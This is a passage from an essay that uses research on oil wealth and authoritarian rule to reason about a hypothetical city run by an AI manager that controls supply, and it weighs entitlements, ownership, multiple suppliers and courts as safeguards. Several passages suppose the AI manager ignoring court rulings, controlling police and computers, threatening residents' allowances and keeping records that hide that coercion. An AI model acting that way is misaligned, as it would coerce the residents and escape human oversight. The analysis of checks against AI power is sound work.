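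Oil-producing countries offer something close to a test, because a government that sells oil can fund itself with little money from its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He tested three explanations. Rulers may use oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so that people demand less from them. They may spend it on soldiers and police. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

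Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also affect how they are governed. They followed individual countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource wealth grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

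Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. Comparing an oil state with its own past shows whether it became more democratic, but not whether it would have done so faster without oil. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without substantial oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

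Andersen and Ross attribute the change to control over oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. If they are right, oil did little to protect dictators until their governments controlled the income from it, which is a reason to worry more about who controls the supply than about its size.

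The estimated effects are modest and depend on when the change is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low, because their calculation includes democracies, and other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place without making democracies less democratic on average.

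A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), examined 36 countries where oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher relative to the overall trend, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Andersen, Hamang and Ross are cautious about saying that the decline in oil caused these changes, since something else might have happened around the time of each peak. Countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind countries without oil on democracy before the peak, and stopped doing so afterward.

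Some researchers dispute the link between oil and authoritarian rule. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and liberty. *Correcting the Resource Curse* suggests that oil may affect which states survive as separate countries, as on the Arabian Peninsula, which would distort comparisons between countries. A review by Ross (2015) reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists, but think there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. That narrower claim seems the safest to rely on.

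### How far the comparison holds

The narrower claim allows that a city that starts with good institutions might keep them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which made a huge discovery more recently. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studied Brazilian municipalities that received offshore oil royalties more or less at random, and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. Residents who have working courts and elections before the manager takes over the supply are probably safer than those who hope to create them later.

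In another respect, the example city could be worse off than any oil state, because a manager with robots may not need anyone's help to stay in power. A ruler with oil still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and they can turn against him.

It is also hard to tell from the evidence how much threats matter. An oil-rich ruler may stay in power because he has frightened people or because he has made them comfortable, and protests that grow as the money runs out fit either explanation. An AI manager might have no desire to stay in power, but that would help little if it took instructions from someone who did.

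### Safeguards

An unconditional entitlement makes threats easier to identify. If the law entitles every resident to 100 a year whatever she does or says, any demand the manager attaches to the payment is plainly a threat. But if the manager breaks the law and withholds the payment, the resident still has only 20. Lawmakers can also change the law, or a court may rule that it guarantees less than people thought. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

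With ownership, a person who refuses is left with 70 instead of 20, even while the manager is ignoring the law. But governments can take property too. Almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies, mostly during the 1970s. A manager might find it harder to take shares from a million voters than assets from a few foreign firms, but only if their votes still counted. Shares would also offer little protection if the manager kept the only record of who owned them.

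Having several suppliers addresses the dependence that McGregor describes. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of refusing to serve a particular resident. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1%. If they share a blacklist, or run copies of the same AI that judge her the same way, it could be 10%. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence. The oil companies colluded to control supply, and exporting governments later did the same through OPEC.

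Barak objects to a benevolent AI dictator. He writes on the blog Windows on Theory that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, and he credits checks and balances for the survival of the United States. Trammell points out that companies racing one another may neglect safety, and suggests that a few leading firms with widely spread ownership might be safer. Wider ownership would share out the profits, but it wouldn't give a resident anywhere else to go if the leading firm refused her.

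A court can help only if the manager has to obey it. A manager that controls the police, the power supply and the court's own computers may be able to ignore rulings against it. Judges would need a way to enforce their rulings that the manager can't switch off, such as separate control over payments.

It also matters who has to go to court. If the manager can stop an allowance at once and the resident has to sue to get it back, she lives on 20 until the judges decide, and she may give in before then. She keeps her 120 during the case if the manager needs a court's permission before stopping a payment. That rule would sometimes leave money with people who turn out not to deserve it, but a city with 1,000 times the output can easily afford that.

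Each of these safeguards makes up for weaknesses in the others. An entitlement gives the court something to enforce, ownership supports the resident while she waits for a ruling, and a second supplier gives her somewhere else to spend what she has. If the city could have only one, a truly independent second supplier might be the best choice, since it doesn't require an official to take the resident's side. But she couldn't pay that supplier without an income of her own.

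If the city decides it must stop the remaining 500 hunters, it could let a court fine each of them 5 a year. The fine would be coercive but limited, and a hunter could contest it without risking his food. Suppose the manager instead threatens to end their allowances, and 490 of them give up hunting within a week. The manager's records would show ten people penalised, although it had threatened all 500 with losing most of what they live on.
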